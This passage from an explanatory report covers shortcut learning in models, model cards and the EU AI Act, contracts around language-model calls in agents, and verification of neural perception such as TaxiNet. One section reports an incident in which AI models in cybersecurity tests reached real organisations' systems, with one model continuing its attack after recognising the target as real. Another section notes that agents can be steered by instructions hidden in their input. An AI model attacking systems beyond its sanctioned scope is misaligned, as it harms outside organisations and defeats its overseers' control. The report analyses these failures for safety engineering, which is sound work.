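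Researchers can check whether a model's answers to questions about medical images depend on the images at all. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 60 Italian medical questions that required interpreting an image. Replacing the images lowered accuracy by 27.9 percentage points for the most affected model and 2.4 points for the least affected. A large fall is better here because it means the model had been using the images. A fall of 2.4 points is fewer than two of the 60 questions, so that model must have found most of its correct answers in the text or guessed them.

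The comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because it uses only sixty questions and the four models differ in many ways besides size. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard medical benchmarks overstates how well models reason about images. Larger models perform better on average in unfamiliar conditions, but these experiments give no reason to think that scale alone removes shortcuts.

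### Finding and removing shortcuts

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to test the model on data from another source. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) studied models that detect fake news and sarcasm in several languages and found that they relied partly on the length of a text. The usual practice of training on 80% of a collection and testing on the other 20% could not reveal this, because length predicted the answer in both parts. The paper recommends adding a test on a different collection and a test that controls for length. The first test can miss shortcuts that both collections share, as DeGrave and colleagues found, and the second requires someone to suspect length beforehand.

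Developers can also search the training data before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast, between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. The networks found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. A dataset in which the networks find nothing may still contain differences that nobody has built a detector for.

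*UNMASK* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence on human suspicion. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns that should not matter for the task. Each proposal comes with a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The system later edits texts to change the pattern and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. This can find candidate patterns the developers had not thought of, but only ones that a language model can notice and express as a rule. The traces that identified a hospital from almost any part of an X-ray would be hard to express this way.

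Removing a known shortcut is easier, though deleting the suspicious feature from the data can fail. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men because it had learned from past hiring decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. For readable models, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) recommends leaving the suspicious feature in, letting the model learn the full bias, and then deleting or correcting the part of the model that contains it.

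Balancing the training data can also improve a model's performance at a new site, but it can lower performance on the training sources. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, equal pneumonia rates raised the AUC in Indiana from 0.641 to 0.732 compared with the most unequal group, but lowered it from 0.899 to 0.739 on the training sources. Balancing requires examples of every combination of source and disease status, so it is impossible when all the infected patients come from one collection and all the others from another. Methods that train a network to ignore an image's source also fail in that case, because the network would have to ignore the disease too.

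*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent alternative that leaves the trained model unchanged. A second model rewrites each input so that the shortcut changes and the rest stays the same, and the trained model's predictions for the original and rewritten versions are combined in a weighted average. Suppose a model rates film reviews and has learned that reviews naming a certain director are usually favourable. It gives one review a 90% chance of being favourable with the name and 50% without it. With equal weights, the average is 70% whichever version the user submitted, so the name no longer affects the result.

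Matton and colleagues prove that this form, with the right weights, gives the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. But the weights depend on the training distribution, and in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled new data. The researchers therefore developed a procedure that selects among several versions of the method. It did better than other methods that work at this stage and came close to models retrained on balanced data. The result is encouraging for an integrator who can't retrain a purchased model, but somebody still has to name the shortcut before the second model can edit it.

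### Is a shortcut harmless if nothing changes?

Some shortcuts may not need removing. Caruana argues that whether a model is correct depends on how people will use it, and that the pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and asthma patients who receive that care are less likely to die. Deleting the asthma term would make the insurer's forecast worse, so only a hospital that uses the model to decide on treatment has to repair it.

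This argument is sound for asthma, because people can see the term in the model and check whether hospitals still send asthma patients to intensive care. It is much weaker for a shortcut that nobody has identified. A hospital that uses an X-ray network can't keep the relevant part of the network's context fixed without knowing which part that is. It might buy a new scanner, or move the old one to another department, with no reason to think that either change affects the network.

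A shortcut can also raise a model's test score without making the model more useful. The pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 came partly from distinguishing NIH patients from Mount Sinai patients, which doesn't help a doctor compare two patients in the same hospital. Within a single hospital, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, even though the test images came from the same two sources as the training images.

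## What are builders told about the AI components they use?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually has not seen the training data and can't tell which shortcuts the model has learned, so it has to rely on the documents published with the model. The nearest equivalent to a chip's safety manual is the model card, a short description of the model from its developer. Large developers also publish system cards, which are longer and report safety tests.

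### From datasheets to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. Each card would report a model's intended uses, the conditions under which its makers evaluated it, and its limitations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records why and how people collected the data. If the developers of the COVID-19 networks had read in a datasheet that all the infected patients' images came from a single collection, they might have suspected a shortcut before training.

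Model cards became common through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has fields for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope field comes closest to the assumptions of use in a safety manual. But Chae, Kim and colleagues point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) that the sections on risks and limitations are optional and often thin.

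System cards also vary in what they emphasise. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared what five large developers had published about their latest models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail about the model acting as an agent. Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint and safeguards, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. An integrator choosing between these models could not simply compare their documentation line by line.

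The results in a system card may also describe a configuration other than the one on sale. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Mythos 5 includes two benchmarks of how well models find unknown software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company runs capability tests of this kind without the safeguards it adds to generally available models, to measure what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but an integrator who takes such a score to describe the product is wrong about the context in which it was measured.

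### Assumption, guarantee or neither?

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed thousands of model cards. The table sorts some typical statements, most of them from that study. The warning about harmful content comes from Chae and colleagues.

| Statement in a model card | Kind | Use to an integrator |
|---|---|---|
| The input may be at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) long | Assumption | The program can check it before every call |
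| The model is "not intended for production" | Assumption, but very broad | It rules out commercial use without naming a condition to check |
| The model writes tweets about Indian politics | Neither | It describes the task but not how well the model does it |
| The model reached a certain score on a test dataset | Closest to a guarantee | It supports a claim about similar data |
| The model may share the biases of the older model it is based on | Neither | It suggests a test but not what to look for |
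| The model "may generate harmful content" | Neither | It gives no condition that makes this more or less likely |

Only the limit on input length could go into a contract unchanged. Test scores come closest to guarantees, but Liang and colleagues found that these scores tend to be averages over a whole dataset, which can hide systematic errors in particular groups. The pedestrian detector's average could likewise hide poor results at dusk.

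Disclaimers were especially common in popular models' cards, appearing in 89.2% of the completed limitations sections among the 100 most downloaded models. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but anyone who uses the model commercially despite the words "not intended for production" has broken the assumption and has no guarantee to rely on. Chae and colleagues criticise the usual safety warnings for leaving out how the developers tested the model, which failures they saw and under what conditions safety gets worse.

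Acceptable use policies prohibit certain uses of a model. They differ from assumptions of use, though the two are easily confused, because a model works just as well when someone breaks the policy. The policy therefore doesn't help builders decide whether the model suits a new system. It also may not be binding. Many developers release models under standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights without restricting purpose, and Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate policy.

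### How many cards state limits?

Liang and colleagues looked at almost 75,000 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training and only 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the completed sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope use.

The largest recent count is by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used a tool that turns the public information about a model into a machine-readable inventory, and ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. The share with limitations was 49% among models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% among models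 with neither.

These figures are probably too low. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, although *Learning From the Best* (2026) mentions that the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion has a section on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. So the similar figures for 2022 (17.4%) and 2026 (16.7%) do not rule out an improvement.

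| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any mention of out-of-scope use | about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Any safety-specific field | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
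| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards, 2026 | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 12 of 18 |

The higher shares come from smaller samples or looser criteria. Mamirov and colleagues counted a topic as present even if the card only touched on it. They also found usage information under 97 different section names, so an integrator or a tool could easily miss it. In the study of the 500 most downloaded models, how much the documentation covered depended mainly on who had developed the model and had almost no relation to the number of downloads.

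Lack of time explains only part of the gap. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with a control group. But Hugging Face's user research found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write. Forty minutes may be enough to write down what the developers already know, but it is too short to discover an unknown limitation, such as an X-ray network's dependence on the position of a patient's shoulders.

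Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of good and bad answers, but Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in a standard way. An integrator who uses one model to check another may therefore not know that both learned from the same source and could share its errors, as the two identical guidance units on Ariane 5 shared a fault.

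### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. Article 53 obliges the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to inform firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must let these firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

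- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date, methods of distribution, architecture and number of parameters;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, and the relevant software versions;
- the technical means needed to integrate it;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
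- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected them.

Several of these items are context assumptions that an integrator can check, such as the software versions and the maximum input size. But none of them covers the conditions under which the model's test results hold. An integrator who wants to know whether a model still works on badly scanned documents, for example, would have to rely on the general duty to explain limitations, and a provider can explain only the limitations it knows about.

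The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. It does not cover models with public weights under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the sample of 500 popular models, 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence. Integrators may therefore get only the voluntary card for many of the models they can download for free.

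Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk AI system, such as one that selects job applicants, and the supplier of a component. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. As of December 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. When they do, the value of these agreements will depend on whether the two firms know what to ask each other, because Article 25 contains no list like the one in Annex XII.

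### Contracts for machine-learning libraries

Developers build and run models with libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines. A library is ordinary code, so its makers can write preconditions for it in Meyer's sense. For *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023), Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues studied 1,565 posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow about four popular libraries to find out which preconditions programmers need. When the accepted answer explained a rule that the questioner's code had broken, they recorded the rule as a contract, collecting 413 in all.

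The most common kind, at 28%, restricted a single argument, which is a value a programmer passes to a routine. Another 16% required one routine to run at some point after another. Some rules combined the two. In the library Scikit-learn, for instance, a programmer who passes one kind of classifier to a search routine must first rescale the data, though the answer did not require this for every classifier. Checking only single arguments or only the order of calls would miss this rule.

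The researchers then read the official documentation for a random sample of routines from two of the libraries, Keras and TensorFlow. The documentation omitted many of the incorrect uses, especially unusual cases. This resembles the mismatches Lewis and colleagues found between teams, except that here the missing facts concern code that its makers could inspect.

Stack Overflow shows only violations that somebody noticed and somebody else could explain. Misusing these libraries can produce slow or statistically invalid results without crashing the program. A programmer who gets a plausible result has no reason to post a question, so silent violations are probably underrepresented. The contracts also cover only the library's code, so a developer could follow all 413 of them and still train a network that recognises hospitals instead of pneumonia.

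### Contracts around a language model

An agent is a program that calls a language model while it runs and acts on the replies, for example by editing files or browsing the web. The model does jobs that ordinary code would otherwise do, such as choosing the next tool or judging whether an action is allowed. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each such call as a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, where C is the call, P is the condition required before it, and Q is the condition expected after it. The call alone can't guarantee Q, because the model's reply varies and depends on the text it was given. The program can rely on Q only where it checks the reply.

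Weng and colleagues name three levels of strength with which a program can impose a condition. Suppose an agent must never delete files. Its developers can ask the model in the prompt not to delete anything (prompt-only), have the program reject every delete command (code-checked), or give the agent no means of deleting files (capability-bound). A prompt-only condition fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in its input, whereas a code-checked one fails only if the check has a bug.

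They examined 496 calls in 40 popular open-source agents. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so they needed an independent standard. They used one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in four separate steps. The first step described what each call had to achieve, without copying any existing checks. The second, which had no access to the code, derived the conditions this job required. The third listed the conditions the program enforced, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the output of every step and made 17,428 judgements in all.

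The program ran checks both before and after 82% of the calls. Only 5.3% of the calls satisfied every condition on the independent list, and the median call satisfied one third of them. The calls did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions. Most of these were partly covered, for example by a check that ran on the program's main path but not on another.

The programs mostly checked the form of a reply, not its meaning. In STORM, an agent that writes research reports, the model has to answer "Yes." or "No." when asked whether a topic is appropriate. The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a reply such as "I cannot judge this" counts as approval. In another system, TradingAgents, the prompt asks for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the program checks only that the reply requests some tool, although the number of indicators and their names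 would be easy to test in code.

The 5.3% figure calls for some caution because other analysts might have drawn up somewhat different lists, although the reviewers agreed closely. The reviewers were also three of the paper's authors, and the same language model carried out all four steps. Most of the 1,697 gaps were also harmless. When the researchers traced the consequences, they found that the missing condition contributed to a possible security failure in only 114 gaps, or 7%. These came from 60 underlying defects, 38 of which caused a failure in tests. A small code change to enforce the missing condition stopped the original failure in all 38 cases but blocked every variant in only 23.

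Of the 22 defects that did not cause a failure, 15 were harmless in the tests because the model, or the service that ran it, refused to produce the dangerous reply. In those cases, the program relied on the context assumption that the model will refuse, which appears nowhere in its code. An integrator who switches to a cheaper or newer model may lose that protection even if the program's code stays the same. The researchers used only one model in these tests, so the same 60 defects could give different results with another.

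Other researchers want to give agents explicit contracts from the start. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes one such proposal, Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts*. Each contract contains preconditions, invariants (conditions that must always hold), governance rules and steps for recovering from a violation. A software library enforces the contract while the agent runs. Because an agent can behave differently on the same input, the contract counts as satisfied with a certain probability, and it limits how far the agent's behaviour may drift. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* itself adds a method for managing such contracts over an agent's lifetime, with a control point outside the agent that enforces the invariants.

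Enforcing a rule at a control point outside the model has the advantage that the model can't override it. The probabilities are harder to reuse. If an agent meets its contract in 99% of its tasks at one company, that figure depends on the company's mix of tasks, just as a service record depends on an operational profile. The study of 496 calls suggests that the difficult part is choosing conditions that cover what the call has to achieve, since most of the programs already had many checks.

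### A test environment that was not sealed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment. Neither firm knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them.

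The tests rested on the context assumption that nothing outside the simulation was within reach. Unlike the limit on horizontal bias in Ariane's guidance unit, this assumption was written down, in the prompt, but nobody had discharged it. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests began is one measure that could have revealed the error. Both firms believed that the models had no means of reaching outside systems, which would have been a capability-bound restriction, but all they had was a sentence in a prompt. The sentence told the models that there was no internet access and did not forbid them to use it, so they had a reason to treat any system they found as part of the exercise.

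The tests also ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its released models, a decision that depended on the same assumption. The company considers omitting them safe only if the test environment is properly contained, and it believes they would have blocked what the models did.

John Rushby's separate contracts for abnormal conditions would apply here, because somebody has to decide what a model should do if the isolation fails. The three models involved behaved differently. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

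The company regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their makers intend). Meyer's rule also places the first fault with the people who ran the tests, since they were responsible for making the precondition true. This explanation is convincing for the early part of each run, when the models had only false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the information as false.

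## Can the assumption about a learned part be computed from the rest of the system?

A model's documentation can state only the conditions that its makers know. If engineers understand the other parts of the system, they can also calculate what those parts need from the model. For the car, the quotient turned the planner's contract into a requirement for a detector that reports obstacles at 78 m. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, do something similar for a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi, without looking inside the network.

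### The aircraft and its network

The network is TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses the two estimates to decide whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

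Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the system into two parts. The first contains the controller and the dynamics (how the aircraft moves after each command), which engineers can model with standard methods. The second contains the camera and the network. An exact model of this part would have to predict the image for every position, light and kind of weather, and then the network's response to that image. The two parts exchange only the aircraft's actual state, which affects what the camera sees, and the network's estimate of that state.

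In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft's position is left, centre or right, with boundaries 2.7 m on either side of the line. Its heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The network can therefore give nine different estimates.

### Calculating the weakest assumption

Let M be the half that engineers can model and P a safety property. The weakest assumption is the condition A for which the following is true of every part N that somebody might connect to M:

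M connected to N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A

A network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies A. In the car example, the range of 78 m is the weakest assumption about the detector. Requiring 100 m would also be safe, but it would rule out detectors that are good enough.

The researchers first check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct, which exposes faults in the controller and dynamics. They then use an algorithm adapted from one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002:

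1. Combine M with the negation of P, so that every unsafe run ends in an error state. Hide everything except the actual states and the estimates.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error state without any further estimate, count that state as an error too. The network can't refuse to let the aircraft move, so the assumption may restrict only its estimates.
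3. Make the result deterministic. Because of the hidden steps, one sequence of actual states and estimates may lead to several different states. Merge these into one, and count it as an error if any of them is an error.
4. Add a state for all the sequences that M never produces, and place no restriction on them.
5. Remove the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that remain are the ones A permits.

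### Wrong estimates that do no harm

Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand part of the taxiway and pointing right. In the model, going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would exceed the heading limit, so it has to turn left. The controller's response depends on the estimate:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
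| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn. The algorithm therefore requires that when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network must report "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" or "centre, pointing right". The last two are wrong but harmless, because the controller still commands a left turn.

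TaxiNet looks much better when judged by this rule than by whether its estimates are exactly right. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing straight, it can safely go straight or turn left, so six of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. In these cases, TaxiNet gets both position and heading right only about 31% of the time, but about 74% of its estimates satisfy the rule. These figures come from the researchers' model, which uses error rates measured on images from their industrial partner and treats errors in position and heading as independent.

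Engineers can test such rules on single images for which they know the aircraft's true state. The rules are somewhat stricter than the weakest assumption, so a network that satisfies all of them also satisfies that assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the rules in training too, so that the network has to avoid only the harmful errors. The industrial partner already uses them to work out requirements for the network.

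### Small assumptions from large models

The aircraft doesn't know its actual state while it taxis, which is why it needs the camera. For use in operation, the researchers therefore calculated a second assumption that mentions only the estimates. Leaving out the actual states can only make an assumption stricter, and for some systems no sequence of estimates would be acceptable at all. For TaxiNet the method worked, even with much finer divisions of the taxiway:

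| Position intervals | States of controller and dynamics | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption stays small enough for people to read and for a computer to check during taxiing. The time needed to compute it grows faster than its size, by a factor of 28 between the last two rows, and a model with more than two quantities could soon become too large.

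The assumption is small because the modelled aircraft moves predictably, but this also limits the assumption's value. It has one state for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. In the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line and each command moves it in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, so the past estimates are enough to work out where the aircraft is. Wind or a slippery surface could move a real aircraft away from its calculated position, and the assumption might then permit a dangerous estimate. The calculation therefore has a context assumption of its own, that the aircraft moves as the model predicts. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe the method can be extended to more realistic models of movement.

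### An assumption that nobody can prove

To discharge the assumption, someone would have to prove that the camera and network together satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They instead use the assumption as a run-time monitor, a small program that follows the network's estimates and stops the system as soon as one violates the assumption.

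They checked this with a probabilistic model of the whole system, taking the network's error rates from 11,108 images. The monitored aircraft never violated either safety property. But the probability that the monitor would have to stop the aircraft tended to 1 as the run became longer. This was true of two versions of the network, though the probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate one.

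Any risk that recurs at every step has this effect. If the network breaks the assumption with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it does so at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, this is 63% after 100 steps and more than 99% after 500. In the simplest version of the model, TaxiNet's errors are much more frequent. At the paper's error rates, about 8% of runs would end at the second estimate. Typically, the network would misread a straight heading as a left one, the aircraft would turn right, and the next estimate would not lead it to turn back.

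The monitor therefore replaces unsafe runs with interrupted ones. This is usually acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop and wait for a pilot, but an aircraft about to land cannot stop. Engineers can use the assumption to identify which errors matter, but they still need a network that rarely makes them.

### Contracts that describe the network's errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume nothing about the images, so they have to allow for estimates that are arbitrarily wrong. Other researchers use data on the errors a network actually makes.

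One way is to use a perception contract, an idea that Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), such a contract is a simplified description of the network that must allow every estimate the network gives, at least in some part of the relevant surroundings. The system must also stay within a chosen set of safe states when the description replaces the network. For a lane-keeping car, the contract might allow the estimated distance from the middle of the lane to be wrong by up to 20 cm. Engineers would then prove that the car stays in its lane for any error within that limit.

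The description has to be loose enough to include the network's real errors and strict enough for the proof to work. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), a forerunner of this work, notes that a description identical to the network would be exact but would not help anyone understand the network or prove the system safe. The paper therefore begins with a proof that the controller is safe with perfect measurements, and uses that proof to guide the search for a description.

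Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The proof about the car or aircraft is rigorous, but the claim that the network stays within the contract depends on the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues object to one method of this kind because it only measures how closely the real network matches the description.

A controller can also use such data while it operates. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a contract that takes the network's estimate and returns a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. The controller can then plan for every value in the set. In their experiments, a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) landed safely on its pad using this method, while a baseline controller failed.

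### Separate error rates for light and dark

If a network breaks its contract, the contract doesn't show how unsafe the system has become. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of an accident directly. It counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true state of the system, then puts these frequencies into a model of the whole system.

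They do this separately for each type of environment. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of straying |
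|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed images | Mixed images | 30.7% |

The last row gives the figure engineers get if they pool all the images regardless of light. It is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and just over half the correct figure for a dark one. An integrator who received only the pooled figure could not tell that it depends on the share of dark images in the collection.

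The method can also reveal a weakness without explaining it. In a second study of a simulated racing car with a laser sensor, the highest probability of failure was 6.9% on a track with four right turns and 33.8% on one with four left turns. Watson and colleagues conclude that it may be acceptable to race the car clockwise, but that its designers should improve it before racing it counterclockwise.

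Often nobody knows in what order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a set of starting conditions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and to which the system returns whenever a scenario ends without failure. The probability of at least one failure in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 3%, this limit is 26% for ten scenarios.

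This requires an expert to list the relevant conditions and supply images of each. Watson and colleagues separated bright from dark images. If a wet surface also confuses the network, each group still mixes wet and dry images, and the calculated probability depends on how many of its images are wet.

### Is the old guarantee still valid in a new place?

Error rates estimated from a sample are also uncertain. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give each estimate a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. They choose the ranges so that all of them contain the true values with a given confidence, such as 95%. A program then searches for the worst case within these ranges. The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the system's probability of success is at least as high as in that worst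 case.

If somebody wants to use the system in a new place, the researchers record new runs there and use them to calculate how confident one can be that the network's error rates still fall within the old ranges. The guaranteed probability of success stays the same, but confidence in it falls if the conditions have changed. A conventional statistical test would only accept or reject the old model.

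Wider ranges are more likely to fit a new place, but they lower the guarantee because they allow worse cases. In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. The agent succeeded in every recorded run under unchanged conditions, but the method guaranteed a success rate of only 58%.

### Probabilistic contracts

Integrators often have several kinds of evidence, such as proofs for ordinary software, a supplier's guarantee for a sensor, and test results for a network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines them. Each contract has a minimum probability that it holds and a level of confidence in that figure. If two parts meet their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both contracts hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, so two parts at 99% give at least 98%. This bound allows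 for the worst case, in which the two parts never fail at the same time.

Their main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The weakest assumption about the camera, the learned component, is then empty, which is the best possible result for an integrator.

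Vin and colleagues proved this part, which covered 35% of the simulated scenes, and spent all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours of tests, they could claim with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole car for the same time gave a lower bound of only 91.55% at the same confidence. In a similar study of a drone that flies along a wall, the lower bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

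The higher figures depend on guarantees that the researchers assumed and did not test. The example's "camera" is a program that adds a little random noise to the true distance. It uses no images, so it can't depend on shadows or any other shortcut. The results apply to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

| Method | Assumption about the images | Guarantee |
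|---|---|---|
| Weakest assumption with a monitor | None | The aircraft stays safe if it moves as modelled, but it may stop at any time |
| Perception contract | They cause no errors outside limits found from data | The system stays within its safe states |
| Scenario-based verification | In each listed condition, they resemble the test images | The probability of failure stays below a limit |
| Unified verification and validation | They resemble a sample recorded in the new place | A minimum probability of success, with a stated confidence that it applies there |
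| ScenicProver's braking example | Simulated noise represents the camera's errors | A minimum probability that the simulated car keeps its distance |

Only the first method works for images unlike any already collected or simulated, and it does so by stopping the aircraft. The other methods need a way to detect that the images have changed.

### What a run-time monitor can see

A monitor can check a condition only if it can observe the quantities involved. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that some conditions concern future behaviour or physical states that the system can't observe, and that others take too long to evaluate. A monitor can't observe the error in TaxiNet's estimate, for example, because it would need the true position to calculate that error.

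Monitoring the estimates for anything unusual may not be enough. Watson and colleagues published part of their counts for an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight. In bright light, TaxiNet estimated this state correctly for 964 images and gave one particular wrong heading for 44. In the dark, it was correct for 499 images and gave the same wrong heading for 621. A monitor that checks for sudden jumps could easily miss such a consistent error.

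The detector that depends on shadows poses the same problem. When it misses the stalled car, it reports an empty lane, and a monitor that checks only the detector's output won't flag this because an empty lane is a normal report. Another sensor, such as radar, could reveal the error if it doesn't fail in the same conditions. An additional sensor could also give the TaxiNet monitor the aircraft's actual position, which would allow the less strict version of the assumption.

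The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. Zheng and colleagues recommend the established Simplex architecture. A capable learned controller operates the system while the monitor detects no violation of its assumptions, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when they fail. The simpler controller might brake, or make a drone hover. This serves the same purpose as Rushby's separate contracts for abnormal conditions. Switching controllers helps only if the alarm comes early enough and the simpler controller doesn't rely on the same faulty estimates.

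Zheng and colleagues also want a perception component to output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a guess. This requires some part of the system to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

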